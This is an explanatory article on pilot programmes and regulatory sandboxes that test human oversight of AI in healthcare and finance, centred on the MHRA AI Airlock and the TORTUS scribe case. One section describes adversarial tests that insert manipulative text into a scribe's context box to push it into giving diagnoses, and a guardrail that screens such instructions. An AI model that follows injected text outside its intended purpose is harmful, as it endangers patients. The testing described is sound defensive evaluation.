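# Pilot programmes testing AI oversight practices in regulated organisations: design, evidence and limits

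## What these pilots test and who runs them

Hospitals, banks and government agencies now use AI systems for regulated work, such as drafting patients' records or looking for signs of money laundering. Regulators expect these organisations to oversee the systems, often by having a person check the output. Pilot programmes test these oversight practices on a small scale before an organisation relies on them or a regulator writes them into its rules.

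One example is a hospital that buys an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, and requires the doctor to read every draft before it enters the patient's record. The managers want to know whether this reading catches mistakes, such as a symptom the patient never mentioned or a missing allergy. Clinicians in British general practices, hospitals and emergency care use TORTUS, a scribe that comes with this requirement. A speech-to-text engine transcribes the conversation, and a large language model (a program that learns from a great deal of text how to produce more of it) turns the transcript into a note. The developer, TORTUS AI, wrote a case study for the *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), published by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK regulator of medical devices. In it, the company acknowledges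 that detecting hallucinations (content with no basis in the conversation) and other errors relies largely on the user's compulsory review, so much depends on how carefully a busy doctor reads.

This kind of compulsory review is an oversight practice, a procedure an organisation uses to check, correct or stop an AI system. The hospital is the deployer (the organisation that uses the system), TORTUS AI is the developer (the organisation that made it), and the doctor is the reviewer (the person who checks an output before or after it takes effect).

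### Pilots, sandboxes, trials and audits

A pilot is a time-limited, small-scale test of a system or procedure, run to decide whether and how to use it more widely. The hospital might try the scribe in two clinics for three months and count the errors that doctors missed before deciding about the other clinics.

A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which a regulator works with selected organisations while they test something under agreed conditions, so one sandbox can hold several pilots. The second phase of the AI Airlock, the MHRA's sandbox for AI medical devices, took in seven products, according to the *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). People also use the word "sandbox" more loosely. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) distinguishes regulatory sandboxes, where regulators and organisations look together for gaps in the rules, from operational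 ones, which can offer companies a controlled virtual environment, data or another route to market. When the MHRA announced the AI Airlock's first participants, it stated that selection was not a regulatory approval.

A clinical trial uses a treatment or device on patients to measure its effect on their health. The MHRA calls such trials of devices "clinical investigations". The AI Airlock's tests are not clinical investigations, and their outputs are not used in patients' care. TORTUS, for example, went through a shadow run, in which testers record the output on real cases but no decision depends on it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, accepts more exposure in its AI Live Testing scheme, which involves real customers, according to Bloomberg's *Barclays, Lloyds, UBS Among Banks Picked by UK FCA for AI Tests* (2026).

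A routine audit comes later than any of these, after the organisation has adopted the procedure. Auditors check at intervals whether staff follow it. An auditor at the hospital could confirm that every note carries a doctor's sign-off without learning whether the doctor read the note. The managers would need a pilot, or something similar, to find that out.

### Kinds of oversight practice

Reading every output takes the most labour, so the hospital could review a sample instead. Suppose a senior doctor rereads 50 notes a month, picked at random, and one note in 500 contains a serious error. The chance that the sample contains no such note is 0.998 to the power of 50, or about 90 per cent, so the doctor would find no serious errors in about nine months out of ten, however carefully they read. Sampling works better for common errors, and when notes are selected for likely errors rather than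 at random. TORTUS AI calculates quality measures for each finished note, and notes that fall short of a set standard can go to a separate facility for finding errors.

Trend monitoring tracks statistics across many outputs instead of judging each one. These statistics show how often the system errs, whether its inputs have changed, and how often staff alter its outputs. FAMOS, a monitoring service from the company Newton's Tree, does this for other companies' radiology AI, and was one of four products to complete the AI Airlock's pilot phase. It tracks data quality, model drift (a change in a system's performance over time) and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny). The law requires medical device manufacturers to carry out post-market surveillance, which means monitoring a device's safety and performance after it has gone into use.

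This monitoring helps little unless someone has the authority to stop a system or return it to an earlier version, and worried staff can reach that person. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the FCA included clear escalation routes and trained oversight functions among its examples of good practice. Device makers can also set limits on updates through a predetermined change control plan, which they agree in advance with the assessing body and which lists the changes they may make to a device without a new assessment. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, drew up such a plan for Safe Summarisation, its tool for patients' discharge summaries. Under that plan, a change that misses its acceptance thresholds does not go ahead.

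An impact assessment, which normally comes first, is a structured questionnaire in which an organisation identifies the risks of an AI use and records how it will manage them. The people who fill it in may never see any of the system's outputs. In outside testing, specialists from another organisation probe the system, but they may know little about the routines of the hospital or bank that uses it.

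How much the AI does on its own limits the choice of oversight practice. The Mills Review, a report to the FCA's board on AI in retail finance, places human involvement on a scale of five roles. Mondaq's *The Mills Review* (2026) lists them as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator calls on the AI when it would help. An approver signs off key steps while the AI acts, and an observer monitors a system that executes actions and logs them for review. The doctor with the draft note is close to an approver. An observer cannot check each output before it takes effect, so oversight has to rely more on trend monitoring and the power to stop the system.

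### Performance, oversight and the rule

A hospital could use a pilot to test whether the AI performs well, whether the oversight catches its failures, or whether the existing rule suits the AI. Pilot reports often treat these as one question, although each needs its own evidence.

Testers measure the scribe's performance by comparing its drafts with recordings, which doesn't require a reviewing doctor. If 980 of 1,000 drafts contain no significant error, the scribe does well by that measure. Oversight concerns what reviewers do with the other 20. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that reviewers correct or reject. The wrongful override rate is the share of correct outputs that they change or reject, and the agreement rate is the share of all outputs that they accept.

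Agreement is the easiest of these to count and the least informative. A careful group of doctors might correct 16 of the 20 wrong notes and needlessly alter 10 of the 980 right ones, while a careless group corrects 1 wrong note and alters 25 right ones. Both groups have changed 26 notes and accepted 974, so both have an agreement rate of 97.4 per cent, but the careful group's catch rate is 80 per cent and the careless group's is 5 per cent.

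The number of mistakes that reach the record depends on both the scribe's accuracy and the doctors' checking. If *e* is the share of drafts that are wrong and *c* is the catch rate, then the share of notes that enter the record with the AI's error intact is *e*(1 − *c*). With 2 per cent of drafts wrong and the careless doctors reading, that share is 1.9 per cent, but with a worse scribe that gets 6 per cent wrong and the careful doctors reading, it is only 1.2 per cent. Delegates at an AI Airlock workshop told the MHRA that users may scrutinise a product less once it has proved reliable, so a fall in *e* could also lower *c*.

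The catch rate is also hard to measure because, in ordinary work, nobody has a list of the wrong notes. Testers can place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the outputs to see whether reviewers notice them.

Whether the rule fits the product is a separate question. TORTUS is a Class I device, the lowest risk class in UK law, and its maker certified it without an outside assessor. It is in that class because its intended purpose is documentation. If the language model starts adding something like a diagnosis to its notes, should the product move to a higher class, and who would notice? The hospital could not settle this by showing that the scribe is accurate and the doctors are attentive. The problem arises because legislators developed the framework largely with unchanging devices in mind. A rule can also fit badly because it requires the wrong thing. For example, careless doctors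 can fully comply with a rule that requires only a sign-off on each note.

### Who runs the pilots

Regulators, deployers, developers and outside testers can all run pilots, and they usually share the work. In the AI Airlock, the MHRA selects the participants, helps to frame their hypotheses and advises on methods. The participants, whom it calls candidates, do the testing. According to the MHRA, the phase 2 candidates carried out all the virtual and real-world tests and analysed the results themselves. The MHRA also told applicants to the first round that they would fund their own studies, including access to data. Most candidates make the products they test, so the evidence on an AI scribe, for example, comes from the company that sells it.

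There are sensible reasons for this. A developer knows its model, has access to the logs and can easily rerun the system on old transcripts. That may be enough to test performance, though the company has an obvious commercial interest in the result. It is less suitable for testing oversight, because the hospital decides how many patients a doctor sees in a morning, how much time is left for reading notes and what training the doctor gets. A developer who tests outside those conditions learns little about how doctors read within them. Shadow runs add to the problem. A doctor who knows that a draft will never enter the record has less reason to read it closely, but may also read it more closely than usual because others are watching.

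Some health pilots involve hospitals. Newton's Tree tested FAMOS at two hospital sites. The MHRA has also set up a separate sandbox, London Region I, announced in *Pioneering AI health innovations regulatory sandbox launched*. NHS providers there will work with up to ten manufacturers to deploy devices in live clinical settings under the MHRA's supervision.

In finance, the firms that deploy AI lead the testing. Barclays, UBS and others test their own applications in AI Live Testing, with support from the regulator, the FCA, and from Advai, a company that specialises in testing AI (FCA, 2026). In *AI Live Testing*, Ed Towers (2026), who heads the FCA's data science unit, defines the system under test to include governance and the human in the loop as well as the model, so oversight is at least within the scope of the test.

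Singapore's pilot centred on outside testers. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation paired 17 deployers with 16 specialist testers in early 2025 and made the pilot an ongoing sandbox that July, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The scheme grants no regulatory approval. *Testing an impact assessment tool for AI use cases*, from the Australian government's Digital Transformation Agency, reports on a pilot of a draft questionnaire that 21 agencies volunteered to try. The Digital Transformation Agency ran the pilot and was also responsible for improving the questionnaire afterwards, so it could use any criticism directly.

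The table lists the main programmes in these three countries. Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) reports that the AI Airlock's third phase, which the MHRA has funding for until 2029, opened for applications in October 2026. The column on questions is based on each programme's design, and a programme designed to cover oversight may still produce little evidence about it.

| Programme | Country | Sector | Dates | Questions it addresses | Source |
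|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Airlock, pilot phase | UK | Health | April 2024 to March 2025 | Performance and rule; oversight in the FAMOS project | MHRA |
| AI Airlock, phase 2 | UK | Health | April 2025 to March 2026, with some testing and analysis until May | Performance and rule; oversight mainly in workshop discussion | MHRA |
| AI Airlock, phase 3 | UK | Health | 2026 to 2029 | Rule; the rest depends on the candidates | Gowling WLG |
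| London Region I | UK | Health | Announced June 2026 | Mainly performance, in live use | MHRA |
| AI Live Testing | UK | Finance | October 2025 to end of 2026 | Performance, oversight and rule | FCA |
| Global AI Assurance Pilot, then Sandbox | Singapore | Any | February to May 2025; sandbox since July 2025 | Performance; lack of human oversight as one listed risk | OECD |
| Pilot of the draft AI impact assessment tool | Australia | Government | September to November 2024 | Oversight, in the form of the questionnaire itself | Digital Transformation Agency |

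## Setting up a pilot: selection, legal permission and test setting

### Framing the question

A hospital planning a pilot has to decide early whether to study the AI, the oversight or the rule, because the choice determines whom it recruits and what it records. Whether an AI scribe is safe is too broad a question to test, but the hospital could find out within months whether doctors in two specific clinics correct at least 80 per cent of the drafts that contain an invented symptom. This narrower question specifies the reviewers, the error and the measure.

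The AI Airlock has four stages. During orientation, the MHRA's team and the candidate study the product and the rules that apply to it. In the planning stage, they look for gaps in those rules and write a test plan with hypotheses, methods and a timetable. The third stage is testing, and the fourth is a review in which they turn the results into recommendations. The MHRA reports that candidates in the second phase joined in October 2025 and wrote most of their plans in November and December. Candidates who ran technical tests spent about five months on them and another month on analysis.

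Planning a pilot tends to narrow what it tests. TORTUS AI first considered studying consultation length, note templates, incomplete recordings and omissions, among other things. Users can customise the templates, so there are hundreds, and covering them all would have required a huge sample. The company settled on two safety mechanisms and the effect of extra text that doctors type in. This made the statistics manageable, but the plan did not test for omissions, such as a missing allergy, or include the doctor's review, since it covered the notes as the software produced them.

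### Choosing participants

For the AI Airlock's pilot phase, the MHRA accepted applications for two weeks in autumn 2024 and received about 40. The Datasphere Initiative's *MHRA* (2026), an outside profile of the programme, gives the number as 36. Two members of the MHRA's team read each application, looking for a benefit to patients, a novel product, a regulatory challenge and a proposal that was ready to be trialled. Applicants who wanted to do more than hold a workshop had to supply their own data and test environment. The team shortlisted nine applicants, interviewed them and chose five. One became insolvent and withdrew, so four completed the phase.

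The MHRA chose seven of the 51 applicants to the second phase. This time it selected a portfolio of products grouped around three regulatory problems: the limits of a product's intended purpose, monitoring and updates after release, and the performance of AI in laboratory diagnostics. All seven candidates took part in workshops, and three also ran technical tests. Human–AI interaction was the regulatory challenge that applicants had named most often, at 13 per cent, but the MHRA did not make it one of the three problems. Workshop participants discussed oversight anyway, and the MHRA later listed the decline of oversight over time among the phase's main insights.

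Choosing candidates who are ready saves a lot of time. TORTUS AI already had 493 simulated consultations on file, and both of its safety mechanisms were in everyday use, so it needed little new engineering. In the pilot phase, the MHRA named its candidates in November and testing ended in March. A company that still had to negotiate access to patient data could have spent all of those months negotiating.

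Recruiting only well-prepared sites biases the sample. Suppose that a quarter of hospitals give doctors training and protected time for reading AI notes, and that doctors there catch 80 per cent of wrong drafts, while doctors elsewhere catch 40 per cent. If the hospitals are equally large, the average is 50 per cent. A pilot that recruits only well-prepared hospitals will find 80 per cent, however many of them it includes. Developers differ in a similar way. TORTUS AI acknowledges that it is unclear how far other scribes have comparable safeguards.

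This bias can sometimes make the results look worse. The MHRA also wanted products that posed a regulatory challenge, so its candidates may fit the existing rules less well than most devices do. Both their readiness and their regulatory difficulties are probably atypical.

A hospital group could reduce selection bias by drawing clinics at random from all those with the necessary software and recording which clinics declined and why. A regulator has less freedom, because it depends on volunteers and has few places. Each candidate in the pilot phase of the MHRA's AI Airlock had a case manager and met the team at least weekly. Phase 3 has £1.2 million a year to spend, according to the MHRA's *Advancing AI Regulation in Healthcare* (2026). Workshop-only places widen the range of products at little cost, but they produce opinions about a product rather than measurements of it. Such places allowed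 the MHRA to include Eye2Gene, a tool for detecting genetic eye diseases, for which data are scarce.

### Legal permission

A sandbox usually leaves most of the law in place. Candidates in the pilot phase of the MHRA's AI Airlock signed terms of engagement that were not legally binding, and they received advice rather than exemptions. The MHRA's team did not review the candidates' technical files or see the datasets they used for testing, so it could not verify that the data would count as clinical data under the medical device regulations. The MHRA considered this appropriate because it was looking for problems in the rules rather than assessing whether products complied with them.

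The EU's general law on AI, the AI Act of 2024, provides for sandboxes. Under Article 57, a provider (the Act's term for a developer) can test a system for a limited time in a framework that an authority sets up and supervises. The test can take place in real-world conditions where appropriate, according to the European Commission's *Regulatory Sandboxes*. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a guide from the German network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, states that the aim is to make the system comply with the law before it reaches the market, and that each project ends with an exit report on the tests and their results.

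Under Article 57, authorities may not fine participants for breaching the AI Act if participants keep to the agreed plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. The protection extends to other laws when the authorities responsible for those laws actively helped to supervise the test and gave guidance on compliance. Participants remain liable for any damage the test causes to third parties. If a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights emerges and nobody can mitigate it effectively, the national authority can suspend the test temporarily or permanently.

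Article 60 of the EU's AI Act allows providers to test some high-risk systems in real-world conditions without joining a sandbox. In its 2024 wording, it applies to the systems in Annex III, including those for education, employment and critical infrastructure, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024). Annex III also includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits, so the article matters to banks and public bodies.

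The provider first submits a test plan to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval. The test may last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by another six after notifying the authority. Suitably qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's outputs. The provider is liable for damage the test causes. After a serious incident, the provider must mitigate the problem immediately, suspend the test until it has done so, or end the test. The authority can also order a suspension under Article 76.

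These conditions require working oversight, but a provider can satisfy them without measuring a catch rate. Both routes are open to providers, not to deployers as such. A bank can apply as a provider if it builds its own credit model, but it needs the developer's cooperation if it buys one. Article 58 does let the bank and the developer apply for a sandbox together.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of EU amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the deadline for every member state to set up at least one sandbox. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It is now 2 August 2027, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, which also reports that the Commission's AI Office may set up a sandbox for the whole EU. The amendments also postponed the main duties for stand-alone high-risk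 systems to 2 December 2027, as the law firm White & Case reports in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, participants will therefore have four months before those duties begin. The AI Airlock's candidates needed about six months for testing and analysis, after at least two months of preparation.

The Omnibus also allows more real-world testing, under provisions that have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. One new provision, *Article 60a*, covers AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as vehicles and aircraft. Member states can choose whether to allow tests of these products outside sandboxes.

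Two further changes affect how organisations prepare. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) notes that in December 2025 the Commission published draft rules on how sandboxes should operate, and accepted comments on them until 13 January 2026. The preamble to the Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains a softer duty on staff training. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff understood AI sufficiently, and now they have to take measures to support that understanding. A pilot could test whether such measures help reviewers catch errors, since carrying them out doesn't prove that they do.

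### Protecting the people affected

The simplest protection is to keep the AI's output out of decisions, as the AI Airlock does. Even what the MHRA called "real-world testing" in the Airlock's second phase used retrospective or synthetic data.

TORTUS AI also had to protect the privacy of real consultations, so it built a system that reran them through different versions of its software without storing the clinical data or showing them to anyone. As a result, no clinician could later reread a real note to check the score that the company's software had given it. Privacy rules can limit the quality of the evidence in this way, so a hospital planning a pilot might ask a small group of patients for permission to keep their transcripts, which doctors could then use to check the automatic scores.

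Under EU law, people who take part in a real-world test outside a sandbox must consent freely and in advance, after learning about the nature and objectives of the test and any inconvenience (text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*). Article 60 lets them withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask for the deletion of their personal data. It exempts law enforcement from the consent requirement where asking for consent would prevent the test, provided the test has no negative effect on the people concerned.

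Consent is difficult in tests of oversight because the reviewers are participants too. If a hospital tells doctors it is testing whether they notice AI errors, they may read more carefully than usual, but if it doesn't tell them, it is secretly assessing its staff. One compromise is to announce that some AI-written drafts over the next six months will contain planted errors, without identifying the drafts or the days. Doctors would know what they had agreed to, and many would probably return to their normal habits over a long enough period.

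Data rules can also affect the choice of test. When testers in an EU sandbox reuse personal data collected for another purpose, the processing must not lead to decisions that affect the people concerned, a condition WilmerHale calls particularly challenging. Testers can still measure the AI's accuracy on old cases, but it is harder to test whether a reviewer would have stopped a wrong decision, because no decision affecting those people is allowed to follow.

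### Choosing the test setting

The setting determines how much a pilot can reveal about reviewers. The table compares the four main options.

| Setting | What happens | What it can reveal about oversight | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | Experts discuss a product and possible scenarios | Unclear responsibilities, ways in which a check could fail, signals worth recording | What people actually do at work |
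| Offline test | Testers run the AI on stored or invented cases | Catch rates on seeded errors, if reviewers take part | The effects of workload, interruptions and habit |
| Shadow run | The AI processes real cases, but its output has no effect | The kinds of error that reviewers would face, and how often | How reviewers act when the output counts |
| Live use | The output enters real work, with safeguards | Actual corrections, reading times and requests for help | Errors that nobody notices, unless testers seed or recheck cases |

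Workshops are quick and need no patient data, so they are useful for finding out who would respond to a warning. Their results depend heavily on how concrete the scenarios are. Participants in an AI Airlock workshop gave weight to disclaimers and the wording of claims when they discussed medical purpose in the abstract, but relied far more on what the product did when they assessed specific products. People may similarly misjudge their own reading habits if asked only in general terms whether they check AI notes.

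Offline tests allow clean comparisons because testers can give two versions of a system the same cases. In the AI Airlock's pilot phase, the company AutoMedica put 436 medical questions to SmartGuideline, a tool that looks up clinical guidelines before it answers. The tool produced no hallucinations, while a model without the lookup produced 23. This is good evidence that the lookup reduced errors on those questions, but the test did not measure whether a clinician would notice a wrong answer. To measure that, AutoMedica would have needed to give clinicians answers it knew to be wrong.

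A shadow run adds real working conditions, such as background noise, interruptions and patients who contradict themselves. It can show which errors get past the automatic safeguards and would reach the doctor. But even if doctors review the drafts, a shadow run can't fully reproduce ordinary reviewing, because nobody will use those drafts.

The FCA's AI Live Testing and the MHRA's London Region I sandbox are potentially more informative about oversight than the AI Airlock because they involve live use. Live use also exposes people to the AI's mistakes. A sensible hospital would start with a shadow run to learn how often serious errors occur, then move to live use in one clinic, with a second clinician rechecking a share of the approved notes. The recheck protects patients and identifies errors that the first clinician missed. Newton's Tree's test of FAMOS came closest of the AI Airlock projects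 to observing reviewers.

### The TORTUS case

The AI Airlock's clearest example of a difference between offline and real conditions comes from tests that TORTUS AI ran itself and reported to the MHRA. The company wanted to know how often its scribe's notes went beyond documentation to include content that could influence a clinical decision, and whether its safeguards reduced this.

It tested two safeguards. The Shell, a hallucination filter, compares each draft with the transcript and any text the doctor has added, then removes or rewrites unsupported statements. The Context Guardrail screens the text that doctors type into a "context box" and is meant to block instructions that would make the scribe act outside its purpose.

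For the offline test, the company used simulated consultations, mostly from public datasets, and added text to the context box in each one. Some of the added text was mild, such as a remark about vitamins, and some asked directly for a diagnosis and treatment plan. The company also passed real consultations through a shadow run. It processed each consultation with both safeguards off, with each one on alone, and with both on. The statistical analysis of out-of-scope content covered 100 offline consultations and 580 real ones.

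Software scored each note by splitting it into short chunks of text and checking whether the transcript supported each one. It sent unsupported chunks to GPT-5.2, a large language model from OpenAI, and asked whether the text would lead to a new or changed diagnosis, would lead to a change in medication, or could plausibly affect a clinical decision in some other way. If any answer was yes, the chunk counted as out of scope, and a note with at least one such chunk went into the out-of-scope group.

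| Measure | Both off | Guardrail only | Shell only | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline: average share of out-of-scope chunks per note | 2.2% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Offline: share of notes with at least one such chunk | 56% | 42% | 13% | 10% |
| Real data: average share of out-of-scope chunks per note | 2.9% | 2.8% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Real data: share of notes with at least one such chunk | 39% | 30% | 17% | 20% |

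In its summary, TORTUS AI credits the Shell with cutting out-of-scope chunks from 2.2 to 0.3 per cent offline and from 2.9 to 1.3 per cent on real data. In the detailed results, these figures compare both safeguards off with both on, and the last figure is 1.2 per cent. The Shell alone achieved almost all of the reduction, so the conclusion changes little. On real data, the results were slightly better with the Shell alone than with both safeguards.

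The Guardrail significantly reduced the share of out-of-scope chunks in offline tests, but the company found no significant effect on real data (p = 0.36). The company's explanation is that real users were not trying to manipulate the scribe. Only 15 per cent of the real consultations had any text in the context box, so the Guardrail usually had nothing to screen. It may still work against a rare attempt at manipulation, but the 87 real consultations with added text are too few to show whether it does. The MHRA's expert committee warned more generally that developers who rely on synthetic or adversarial tests may prepare for conditions that rarely occur and miss the variety of real use.

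The 39 per cent figure is the share of notes with at least one unsupported statement that GPT-5.2 classified as capable of affecting a clinical decision, not the share in which the scribe offered a diagnosis. One such statement told the patient to seek help if symptoms worsened, which the doctor had not advised. With both safeguards off, about 3.0 per cent of the text in real notes lacked support in a larger sample of 1,745 consultations, and 2.9 per cent was out of scope in the sample of 580. Nearly every unsupported statement therefore seems to have counted as out of scope, which makes the "scope" measure close to a plain measure of hallucination.

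The share of affected notes also depends on their length. If a share *p* of chunks is out of scope and these faults occur independently, the share of affected notes among those with *n* chunks is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The figures from real data without safeguards (2.9 per cent of chunks and 39 per cent of notes) fit notes of about 17 chunks, and the offline figures (2.2 and 56 per cent) fit notes of about 37. Longer notes may therefore explain much of the gap between the two shares of affected notes. TORTUS AI attributes the higher offline share to the manipulative text it had inserted, but that text should also have raised the share of faulty chunks, which was lower offline than on real data.

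The scoring method is another reason for caution. The company wanted clinicians to label notes using a checklist from an MHRA workshop, so that it could develop its measure against their judgement. The workshop did not produce the checklist, and the company chose an AI judge because time was short and thousands of notes needed scoring. The MHRA had warned in the AI Airlock's first phase that a language model judging another's output may reinforce the other's errors. Both the Shell and the scoring software check for text that the source does not support. If they miss the same errors, the Shell will look more effective than it is.

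The analysis also reports only precision, the share of chunks that have support. A filter can raise precision by deleting text, including true statements that it wrongly flags as unsupported. The analysis would have needed to measure omissions to detect this. TORTUS AI concludes that a system for reducing hallucinations should be considered for all AI scribes. The large reduction on real consultations is reasonable evidence that the Shell removes much unsupported text, but weaker evidence about how many dangerous errors remain.

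The shadow run in this case provides no evidence of how reliably doctors would correct the notes. With both safeguards on, 20 per cent of real notes would still reach the doctor with at least one suspect statement. The share of all notes entering the record uncorrected would be 4 per cent if doctors corrected 80 per cent of those notes, and 19 per cent if they corrected 5 per cent.

The results also bear on whether the scribe belongs in Class I. TORTUS AI argues that producing out-of-scope content moves the scribe into functions that belong to Class IIa, a higher risk class, but notes that current guidance classifies software by its intended purpose, not its failures. Under this approach, an invented diagnosis is a safety fault for the developer to control, while a feature designed to suggest diagnoses could change the product's class. The results give regulators a reason to monitor such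 faults in low-risk devices. They don't establish how many faults should trigger reclassification, and the company did not propose a threshold.

### Fixing success and stopping criteria

TORTUS AI hypothesised that its safeguards would reduce hallucinations and out-of-scope content. Any significant fall in these errors would have confirmed its hypotheses, however many remained. A hospital deciding whether to buy a scribe needs a stricter criterion and should write it down before seeing any results. Otherwise, a manager who already favours the product can call almost any improvement a success.

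Throughout the second phase, the MHRA found that a statistically significant result may not be clinically important. In a large enough sample, a fall in out-of-scope chunks from 2.9 to 2.8 per cent would be statistically significant, but few doctors would notice it. Members of the MHRA's expert committee discussed a target of fewer than one error in 100 for automatic transcription. Clinicians replied that they could not guarantee this accuracy in their own notes either. Participants preferred to combine the frequency of errors with their severity, which seems right, since one wrong drug dose matters more than ten misspelt names. A hospital could also measure the errors in notes that doctors write without AI, for a fair comparison.

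Stopping criteria need the same precision. Suppose the hospital will tolerate one serious uncorrected error per 1,000 approved notes, plans to recheck 1,000 notes, and will stop the pilot at the third such error. The chance of stopping is about 8 per cent if the true error rate is one in 1,000, which is acceptable, and about 88 per cent if it is five in 1,000. Stopping at the second error would catch more bad procedures but also halt more good ones. The hospital can weigh that trade-off calmly before the pilot starts. It should also decide in advance who has the authority to halt the pilot and how the clinic will write its notes the day after a halt.

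The plan also has to cover software changes. AI Airlock candidates pointed out that when a product runs on another company's language model, its behaviour can shift in ways that are hard to trace to a particular update. If the model changes halfway through a pilot, the errors before and after may in effect come from two different products. The hospital can ask the developer to keep the version fixed until the pilot ends. If the version has to change, for instance to fix a security flaw, the hospital should record the date and count later results separately.

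## Measuring whether reviewers catch AI errors

TORTUS AI's shadow run did not measure how many of the suspect notes doctors would correct. To find out, a hospital has to determine which drafts were wrong, record what doctors did with them, and compare the outcome with what the AI or the doctors would have achieved alone.

### What remains wrong after review

Let *p* be the AI's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the wrongful override rate. The errors that reviewers miss make up a share *p*(1 − *c*) of all outputs, and the correct outputs that they spoil add (1 − *p*)*f*. The share still wrong after review is therefore

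*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

This holds if reviewers properly fix every error they catch and if every override of a correct output does damage. But a doctor may replace one wrong dose with another, or harmlessly reword a correct sentence. Testers should therefore judge the final text rather than count edits.

Without review, the share of wrong outputs is *p*. Review lowers it only if *pc* is greater than (1 − *p*)*f*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *f*/(*c* + *f*). The more accurate the AI, the fewer correct outputs reviewers can spoil before review adds more errors than it removes. In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts, 20 of them wrong, the careful group of doctors leaves up to 14 wrong notes (4 missed errors and 10 needless changes). The careless group leaves up to 44 (19 and 25), more than twice as many as there would be without review.

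Needless changes may do little harm. The careless group's reading was still worthwhile if the one error it caught would have done more than 25 times as much harm as the average needless change. A hospital can add weights for harm to the formula, preferably before it sees the results.

A pilot also needs to measure how often doctors make mistakes without AI. If 50 of every 1,000 notes they write themselves contain mistakes, even the careless group's 44 is a slight improvement, but if only 10 do, even the careful group's 14 is worse.

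A dermatology experiment shows why both comparisons matter. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered each question unaided. They then saw the answer from CORA, a language-model system that cites passages from medical guidelines and a textbook, and could keep or change their own answer. The counts in the table were calculated from the published results.

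| Decisions | CORA right | CORA wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician right before seeing CORA's answer | 473 | 48 | 521 |
| Physician right afterwards | 577 | 31 | 608 |
| Physician wrong afterwards | 67 | 61 | 128 |
| Total | 644 | 92 | 736 |

CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, or 12.5 per cent. Physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of those 92, a catch rate of 34 per cent. They ended with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where CORA was right, or 10.4 per cent. With these rates, the formula gives an error rate of 17.4 per cent after review. The physicians alone had been wrong in 29.2 per cent of cases, so CORA made them much more accurate, but they were still less accurate than CORA alone. In 61 of the 67 cases where CORA was right and the physician ended with a wrong answer, the physician had started with a wrong answer and did not adopt CORA's.

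*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning compared with conventional resources. In the same trial, the model alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials in which physicians with AI outperformed physicians without it but did not reliably outperform the AI alone. If a pilot compared only physicians with and without AI, results like those of the two later trials would look like successes for human review, although they are evidence that the AI helped.

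### How many errors a pilot needs

Suppose the hospital examines 1,000 ordinary drafts, finds that 20 were wrong, and learns that doctors corrected 12 of them. The catch rate is 60 per cent, but with so few errors chance could have moved it a long way. The Wilson interval, a standard measure of the uncertainty in a share, is

[*ĉ* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*ĉ*(1 − *ĉ*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

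where *ĉ* is the observed catch rate, *n* is the number of errors and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With *ĉ* = 0.6 and *n* = 20, it runs from about 39 to 78 per cent.

If the doctors also introduced errors into 10 of the 980 correct drafts, 18 notes would be wrong after review, compared with 20 without it. But given the interval for the catch rate, the number of wrong notes could be from 14 to 22, so even after 1,000 notes the hospital wouldn't know whether review had reduced errors.

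Adding drafts makes the estimated catch rate more precise only to the extent that it adds errors. To estimate a catch rate near 90 per cent to within 5 percentage points, testers need about 139 errors (1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05², rounded up). At an error rate of 2 per cent, they would need about 6,950 drafts to get that many. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that clinicians in a simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that speed, the doctors would need more than 520 hours to edit all 6,950 drafts. The wrongful override rate is much easier to estimate because correct drafts are plentiful. An observed rate of 1 per cent among 980 correct drafts is accurate to within about 0.6 percentage points.

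Very small samples can yield very imprecise estimates. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* estimated how strongly a biased AI answer affected the odds that physicians' second attempts were no better than their first. The 95 per cent interval for the odds ratio ran from about 6 to 5,868, so the data support an increase in those odds but barely constrain its size.

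Measuring how often reviewers catch errors requires knowing which drafts are wrong. In the pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of them for errors. Such assessments are an easy way to learn what kinds of error occur, but they can't be used to calculate a catch rate because physicians can't report errors they overlook.

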